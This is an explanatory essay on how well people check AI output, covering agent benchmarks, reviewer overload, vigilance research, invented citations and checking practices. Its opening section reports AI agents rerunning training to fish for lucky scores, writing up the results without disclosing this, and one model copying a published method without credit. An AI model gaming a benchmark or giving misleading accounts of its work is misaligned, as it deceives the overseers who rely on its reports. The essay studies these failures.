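*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the agents did have a number to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. It then compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen.

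By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after the same amount of training time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to be a copy of earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If such a method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 from luck, the best of five runs will average about 62.3 without any improvement in the method. Both models recognised in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the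 model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or were based on earlier work. Owen and Bye do not call the write-ups directly untrue, and a reader who checked each sentence might have found no false statement, as with the contract summary that left out clause 31. The researchers found the problems because they read the transcripts and knew the earlier research. They had to check every result this way, which takes up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

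Kirgis and colleagues found no such inflation in their agents' papers. This may be because their agents had no score to beat, but the main runs also used a different model, and neither study tested this explanation. Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying that method without acknowledging it, and still did not match the original.

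### Paid professional work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can do freelance jobs, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, well enough for a paying client to accept the work. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

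That rate has risen quickly. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The evaluators still found the best agent's work inferior on about five projects in six. Before the evaluators saw the work, a second agent played the role of a demanding client, opening the files and requesting revisions until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Much of the work that people rejected had presumably passed this AI review.

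One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block. Someone who looked only at the picture would have approved it, and the client would have discovered the problem when they asked to see the same room from another angle. The evaluators could see the mismatch because they compare files as well as pictures. In another project, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring around a different stone. Its ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone had a careless, rounded shape that a professional would not have delivered.

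Work that fails this strict standard can still be useful. A client with little money might accept a worse animation, and a designer might save hours by starting from the AI's ring. The published results also lack a human baseline like METR's 68%. Evaluators might judge a second professional's work as good as the first's only some of the time, so even a perfect agent might not score 100%.

In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals write tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole instead of checking it against a list of requirements. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, but according to the Center for AI Safety, it agrees with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. Small differences in scores are hard to interpret because the experts themselves disagree.

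The latest models still fall short, at least at one employer. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications.

### What the experts knew

Maintainers think about the next person who will edit the code. One FrontierCode task was to write a single function, LOG_WARNING, to handle all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The screen shows the same text either way, so testing the output can't reveal the fault. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the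 rest will still go to the screen. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

Experts also know things about the setting that nobody wrote into the task. A maintainer who rejects a design may know where the project is heading or why it abandoned a similar idea. Nguyen had spent months on the question he gave the agent, so he could tell that a few failed signals did not settle it. Researchers at Epoch AI adjusted Sol's score for training time to judge whether anyone would want to use the method, which the raw score did not measure.

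*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the expert simply looked at the results. One scientist and a team of AI agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York used X-rays to map how tiny rods line up in a thin film. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The scientist wanted a finer map, and an agent confirmed that the minimum step between measurements was 0.01 mm.

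The scientist noticed on a plot of the measurements that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but it had no effect on where the instrument measured. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. In engineering terms, the first agent had verified the setting, while the scientist had checked whether it had the intended effect. A test comparing the spacing of the points with the setting would have been easy to write, but until then nobody had reason to think one was necessary.

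The scientist also noticed that the agents had fitted orientations to data with no valid peaks, and that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of the film's two structures. Someone who knew what the film should look like could see these mistakes in the plots. The agents also caught mistakes by the scientist. They corrected a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten, and used calibration data to show that a stated distance to the detector was inaccurate.

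Across three experiments, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text the team exchanged but caught someone else's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. Most corrections involved at least two participants in making, noticing or fixing the error. The study covered one scientist at one instrument, and AI models did most of the counting, though human annotators and other models checked samples. The transcripts contain only the errors that someone noticed, so they can't show what share of its errors the team caught.

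## What happens to checking when output is fast and plentiful?

With a language model, someone who knows little about a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. The expert who has to approve it then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. Tate and Yang report in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that they heard this from managers on an industry panel. By their estimate, the writer used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer about 20%, but the reviewer now does more than 80%. These are impressions, not measurements, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a report takes three hours to review and the reviewer has 30 hours a week, a colleague who produces a report every 30 minutes can fill her week in five hours.

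### Fifty items and time for ten

Suppose a reviewer receives 50 items, 10 of them bad, and has time either to check 10 items carefully or to skim all 50. A careful check catches a bad item 80% of the time, and a skim catches one 30% of the time. Assume she never rejects a good item.

| What the reviewer does | Bad items released | Good items released | Share of released items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
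| Checks a random 10, releases the other 40 unread | 8.4 | 40 | 17% |
| Skims all 50 | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| Checks a random 10, holds back the other 40 | 0.4 | 8 | 5% |

If 10 of 50 items are bad, a random sample of 10 contains two bad items on average. A careful check of that sample catches 80% of them and misses 0.4, while the other eight bad items go out unread. The overall catch rate is therefore only 16%. Skimming all 50 items does slightly better, as would any skim that catches more than 16% of the bad ones.

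Careful checking can still work better if the reviewer knows where to look. If the ten items she checks include at least four of the bad ones, she releases 6.8 bad items or fewer. She might find that many by starting with subjects where the model has failed before, but she has little to guide her when all the items look equally polished.

Holding back the unchecked items is by far the safest policy, but it withholds 32 good ones. If, as before, a good item is worth one unit and a bad one does L units of harm, skimming is worth 40 − 7L and holding back is worth 8 − 0.4L, so holding back is better once L exceeds about 4.8. Above 20, releasing nothing is better still. But a reviewer whose manager is waiting for 50 items may not be free to deliver eight, and Tate and Yang found that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes just "let it go".

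Patent examiners seem to check less thoroughly when they have less time. Naito cites research on American examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after they are promoted. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### Long shifts and rare errors

Experiments on attention suggest that the reviewer won't keep catching the same share of errors all day when there are few to find, although the calculation assumes she will.

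In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements of the hand. They missed more of these movements the longer they watched, and Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that this decline was well established after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A document is easier to check than a dial because the reader can go back over it, but someone who approves an agent's actions as they scroll past is in a position closer to that of Mackworth's participants.

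People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a game based on airport screening spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

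Experts are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe with specialists who read breast X-rays. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common.

Adding reviewers can lead to more missed errors if they decide by majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people labelled images for training AI. When only 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. If each of three people independently misses 55% of targets, their majority vote misses about 57%. Letting any one of them reject an item would catch many more targets but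 also cause more false rejections.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and argued that this makes many of the misses easy to prevent. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. Both studies used images, and finding a wrong figure in a report takes more than visual search. But the errors in AI work can be about as rare as the targets in these experiments. Naito cites a study of clinical notes in which language models invented something in 1.47% of cases and left something out in 3.45%.

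### Worse judgment or a higher threshold

A reviewer may catch fewer errors because she has become worse at telling bad work from good, or because she now needs stronger grounds to reject anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. Suppose every output makes her suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of good outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her suspicion of bad outputs follows the same curve with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, d′, measures how well she can tell good outputs from bad. She rejects every output whose suspicion level exceeds her threshold, which psychologists call the criterion.

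| Reviewer | d′ | Threshold | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| With poorer discrimination | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| With a higher threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

The catch rate falls by the same amount whether a reviewer gets worse at telling good output from bad or raises her threshold for rejecting it, so it can't show which has happened. *Beyond detection rate* makes this criticism of much vigilance research. The false-rejection rate, the share of good output she rejects, can distinguish the two because it rises when her discrimination gets worse and falls when her threshold goes up. The remedies also differ, since a reviewer who can't see the errors needs better evidence or more expertise, while one who has raised her threshold needs a reason to lower it.

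When targets are rare, people seem to raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher on average when targets were rare, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure is probably lower. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

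The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets. People who review AI work seldom learn right away whether their judgment was correct, so the effect may be weaker in an office than in the laboratory.

The cause of the vigilance decline is less clear. Klein and Feltmate trace a dispute that began in 1963, when one pair of researchers blamed a higher threshold and another blamed poorer discrimination. Discrimination can seem to get worse when people already make hardly any false alarms or when they stop watching for a while. Klein and Feltmate still think it may really decline in some tasks.

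A higher threshold can be a sensible response to better AI. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. If a share p of outputs is bad, her best threshold is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

| Share of outputs that are bad | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Bad outputs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
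| 20% | 62% | 4.5% | 76 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% | 34 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

As the AI improves, a reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors, though fewer get past her in total. That total can rise if output grows. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% but she receives four times as many outputs, she will accept about 36 bad ones instead of 34.

She could keep her threshold at 1 and still catch 84% of the errors. But if 1% of outputs are bad, then out of every thousand outputs she would reject about 157 good ones to catch eight bad ones. This trade-off makes sense only if a missed error is about 99 times as harmful as a false rejection. That may be true of drug doses, but few offices would accept so many false rejections for slides.

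Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a similar conclusion from the time that checking takes. In his model, the longer a reviewer looks for an error, the likelier she is to find it, but each further minute helps less. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time spent, including the time that missed errors cost later, should let through a fixed share of bad work:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error, R is the time needed to repair it, and c is the time lost if the checker misses it. With Lijo's example values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, q†, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, is about 0.85%. If 20% of drafts are bad, the checker should spend about 16 minutes on each, which catches 96% of the errors. If 1% are bad, she should spend less than a minute on each and catch about 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of all drafts go out with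 an error. Lijo writes that a better model therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through, until the model's own error rate falls below q†.

In the model, the reviewer knows the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, she would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is misinformed about the rate, using an AI reviewer that checked business briefs against company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, out of nine. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment tested a language model, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

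People do seem to relax after good results. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a fault that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling confident. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious mistake makes people more careful only briefly. (Some researchers have tried adding known targets to a search for much the same reason, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.)

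### Invented citations

Court filings are unusually good evidence of what gets past reviewers, because a lawyer signs each one, the other side has good reason to look for faults, and judges publish their rulings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors. It listed more than 1,400 from three years, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The number of decisions seemed to be growing exponentially until it levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter.

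Nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI, so these figures don't give an error rate. They also include people who represented themselves. If the use of AI kept growing while the number of decisions stayed level, lawyers may have become more careful, or the models may have invented fewer cases. Some lawyers cite invented cases again after being caught. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned one who promised to stop and then cited more of them in the next sentence.

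Naito describes a Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that did not exist and the trial judge relied on them in an order. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025. Either the lawyer or the judge could have found the problem by looking the cases up.

Scientific papers have the same problem, even after peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, in 2025. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. The data come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, which scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and found invented references in about 1% of them. Another analysis, which Naito cites, found at least two probably invented references in about 5% of papers accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

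Part of that gap may come from how strictly each group defined an invented reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references, but checking by hand confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found a similar rise at three language technology conferences. Nearly 300 papers from 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

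Some references were untraceable before chatbots became popular. *GhostCite* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 security paper that cites a conference paper called "Heimdallr", which does not appear in the proceedings. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cites an article on watermarking by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", which the researchers could not find. This second reference looks much more like a language model's work, because the names are common and the journal title is easily guessed.

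None of these studies measures how often reviewers catch invented references, because they cover only papers that passed review, and reviewers may have rejected others for the same fault. An invented reference also doesn't mean that a paper's results are wrong. Looking up 50 references at a minute each would take a reviewer most of an hour, to find a problem that affects perhaps one to five papers in a hundred. Most reviewers would rather spend that hour on the experiments. Some now also seem to save time by having AI write their reviews. Naito reports that an estimated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated.

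### Work for colleagues and volunteers

Office work leaves no such public record, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. In September 2025, the researchers who coined "workslop" published a survey of 1,150 American office workers. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of nearly two hours dealing with each case. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

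The $9 million figure depends on people's guesses about how they spent their time, multiplied across a whole workforce. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as workslop and whether AI had produced it, and they may have mistaken a colleague's own useless memo for AI output. The survey did not measure how much time the same people lost to bad work before chatbots, or how much time AI saved their colleagues. BetterUp, which took part in the research, sells coaching to employers and has an interest in the problem. The survey is decent evidence that many people have had this experience, but its cost estimate is weak.

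Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* that Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, complained about people passing unreviewed AI output to their coworkers. Southern also points to growing demand for freelancers who clean up AI work, though that demand would grow with the use of AI even if the share of bad work stayed the same.

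Volunteers have even less protection, because anyone can send them work. The small team that maintains curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, paid rewards for years for reports of security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. A language model can write a plausible report in a minute, but each report the team received took three or four people between half an hour and a few hours to check. If three people spend an hour on each report, the team spends 60 person-hours for every real flaw.

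Good reports are rare here, so tired maintainers may reject a real flaw. They can't skim the reports, because a single missed vulnerability could affect an enormous number of users. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending bad reports. He doesn't object to AI itself. A few months earlier, a researcher who used AI tools to examine curl had sent him a list of possible faults, which led to dozens of fixes.

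### Limiting what comes in

Ending the rewards reduced the incentive to send reports and left the reviewing as it was. Naito argues that institutions which accept work from anyone will need measures of this kind. He writes the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewers' total time. If the load, V × L, grows by a percentage every year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds the capacity. With a load that grows 30% a year and a fixed staff, doubling the staff postpones that point by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

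Better AI doesn't necessarily help. In one of Naito's examples, applications to an agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half. His argument is theoretical, and he has not measured any institution's load or capacity. It also applies only where people have to judge the work. If programs could reliably check a growing share of submissions, the load on reviewers might not grow.

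On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". At that rate of growth, doubling the number of moderators would keep up with submissions for about two years.

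Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and the number might have been higher without it. But a limit per person does nothing about people who submit one paper a month, or about new submitters. It also makes a careful researcher with three good papers wait, because it ignores quality. Naito sees ignoring quality as an advantage, since judging it would take up the time the cap was supposed to save.

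### Who is responsible for the check?

Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, writes about the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Someone writing a report usually knows when it is finished, but a person checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or when to stop looking. Finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking, while finding none can feel like wasted effort. Feigh also describes a double bind that the engineer David Woods identified in 1985, in which the machine makes the decisions in practice but the person remains responsible for them. She concludes that workers who have to answer for AI's output must get the time, training and authority to check it.

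Feigh cites real productivity gains in office work alongside a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing they had been faster. She says that such studies don't establish how much work checking adds in every case. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, goes further than Feigh does and takes Feigh's article as evidence that AI is more trouble than it is worth. Lijo's figures for GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional tasks, also count against that reading, because they show that checking uses up most of the time saved but not all of it. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert reviews each result and redoes the failures, GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of 1.12 to 1.39.

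Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers' duties to the court require them to check AI's work by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. He bases this on professional duty and does not measure the time saved. How well the argument holds depends on the task. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the point it is cited for. For a difficult case, that may take as long as doing the research without AI.

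Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, thinks some employers don't expect the checking to work. He calls a person who is helped by a machine a "centaur", and a person who has to help a machine, at the machine's pace, a "reverse centaur". In one of his examples, a hospital dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to approve an AI's readings faster than anyone could check them. Their real job, in his view, is to take the blame when the AI misses a tumour. Naito cites a similar idea from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

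Others insist that a named person be responsible. In the Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, one practitioner says that lawyers must answer for the work on their cases, whether a person or an AI model did the research. On this view AI changes little, since senior lawyers have always signed work that juniors drafted. Tate and Yang add that an AI system can't have legal duties, so people have to be accountable. A client harmed by bad advice needs someone to hold to account, and a lawyer who could lose her licence has a reason to look up the cases.

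Doctorow objects to responsibility without control, and someone who supports naming a responsible person could accept that objection. They could still disagree about whether making someone responsible leads to better checking. The pilots in Mosier's study did not make significantly fewer errors when the researchers tried to make them feel more accountable. In the example with 50 items, the threat of punishment would not give the reviewer time to check more than 10. It would give her a reason to hold back the other 40, but that helps only if her employer lets her.

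Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The article also says they should remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules don't cover most drafting of memos and summaries.

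The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer.

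## Which checking practices help people catch more errors?

Researchers have tested several checking practices by giving people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers. Some of the practices help people catch more errors, but the gains are mostly modest, and people may also reject more correct answers. Paying people for accuracy and telling them how they did also helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but that requires someone to know the right answers in advance, which the practices below don't.

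### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In one checking practice, the reviewer writes down her own answer before opening the AI's. Someone who sees the AI's answer first tends to start from it and adjust, which psychologists call anchoring. If the reviewer already has her own answer on paper, she will notice if the two disagree and will have to explain why.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to keep people from quickly accepting suggestions. These workers chose an answer before seeing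 the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Group | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown straight away | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies people did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%). The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

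A later experiment suggests that the benefit is easily lost. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI gave the wrong assessment. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But once the people who had judged first saw the assessment and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43.2% of them were right. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

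Many people therefore gave up a correct answer once they saw a wrong one. A reviewer who decides first should probably go back to the source whenever the AI disagrees with her, and change her answer only if she finds a reason to there. Agudo and colleagues did not test this rule. They also found that deciding first can lead to fewer correct judgments when the AI is right. In the two cases where it was, 35.1% of the people who judged first judged both correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

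Doctors did about equally well whether they consulted an AI before or after writing their own assessment, in a trial described in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors' answers before they saw the AI's. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but doctors who consulted the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who wrote their own assessment first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was not significant. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the trial provides little evidence about catching its errors.

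In the same trial, the doctors who made their own assessment first then pasted it into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its answers seem to have shifted towards what the doctor had written. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should keep her own answer out of the prompt.

Other results are mixed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct initial answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

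Time pressure seems to weaken the practice of working without the AI first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and its influence grew when they had to hurry. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with plenty of time best maintained the quality of their essays when they got access to the AI late, but under time pressure, those who had it from the start wrote the best essays.

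Often the reviewer can't produce her own answer first, because she asked the AI for a report she has no time to write. But before opening the report, she can write down what it must contain and what would make her reject it, which engineers call acceptance criteria. These should help for the same reason that deciding first does, because a reader who starts with the report tends to ask whether it seems good enough. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiments above tested writing answers first, not criteria.

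### Seeing the evidence without the verdict

An AI fact-checker can show a person its verdict, its reasoning or only the material it found. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

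The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, where its verdict was right only about 60% of the time. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3% of these sentences, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the AI's verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, which is not a significant difference.

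Showing people both the reasoning and the verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. But when the verdict was wrong, they did worse than they would have without help, even though the screen warned them that it might be wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Neither search results alone nor two opposing arguments side by side made much difference.

The researchers tested nine kinds of help, and only the quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. Even if none of the nine worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance of a result this strong. In a follow-up, majority-vote accuracy was 84.5% for people with the quotations and 71.3% for an earlier group without help, but the people with the quotations may also have had more practice. With practice, people without help improved from 75.1% right on the full set of sentences in the first round to 82.7% in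 the last. By then, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences. Showing the verdict and confidence along with the quotations made people significantly worse.

Hiding the verdict seems most useful to people who are new to a task, while showing it can hurt the performance of people who have become good at it. The experiment by Si and colleagues comparing Wikipedia passages with ChatGPT's explanations is consistent with this, though the passages took much longer to read.

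*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people only when the AI was right. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. When people do see the AI's answer, adding an explanation may not help them judge it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Reading its explanation then made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

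A reviewer can try this without special software by asking the model to quote the relevant passages word for word, with page numbers and without drawing a conclusion. She should check that the quotations are real, which the fact-checker in the experiment did automatically. The model still selects the passages, so they may all favour one side.

### A warning about the particular case

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't show reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026 by the team behind the earlier trial of doctors with AI training, tested more specific warnings. Seventy-two doctors, all trained in using AI, worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. This time, one group of doctors also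 saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may recover roughly half of such a loss, though the two trials used different models and doctors. The interval is wide, so the true effect could also be very small. Because the doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

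The warnings came from other AI models. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were each meant to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if it was 100%. The doctor only has to glance at the screen, while the hospital has to run three more model queries per case.

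The overall score does not show what doctors do when the light is wrong. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors without a light, 80% when it is red and 20% when it is green, because green reassures her. (Ignore orange.) If the light is red on a share s of the errors, her catch rate in percent is

80s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 60s

A light that flags 90% of errors raises the checker's catch rate to 74%. A light that flags 20% lowers it to 32%, which is worse than having no light. The light has to flag more than a third of errors to help.

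The planted errors were probably easier for the other models to spot than a model's own errors would be, because the researchers wrote them and the models doing the rating had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models do share many of their natural errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

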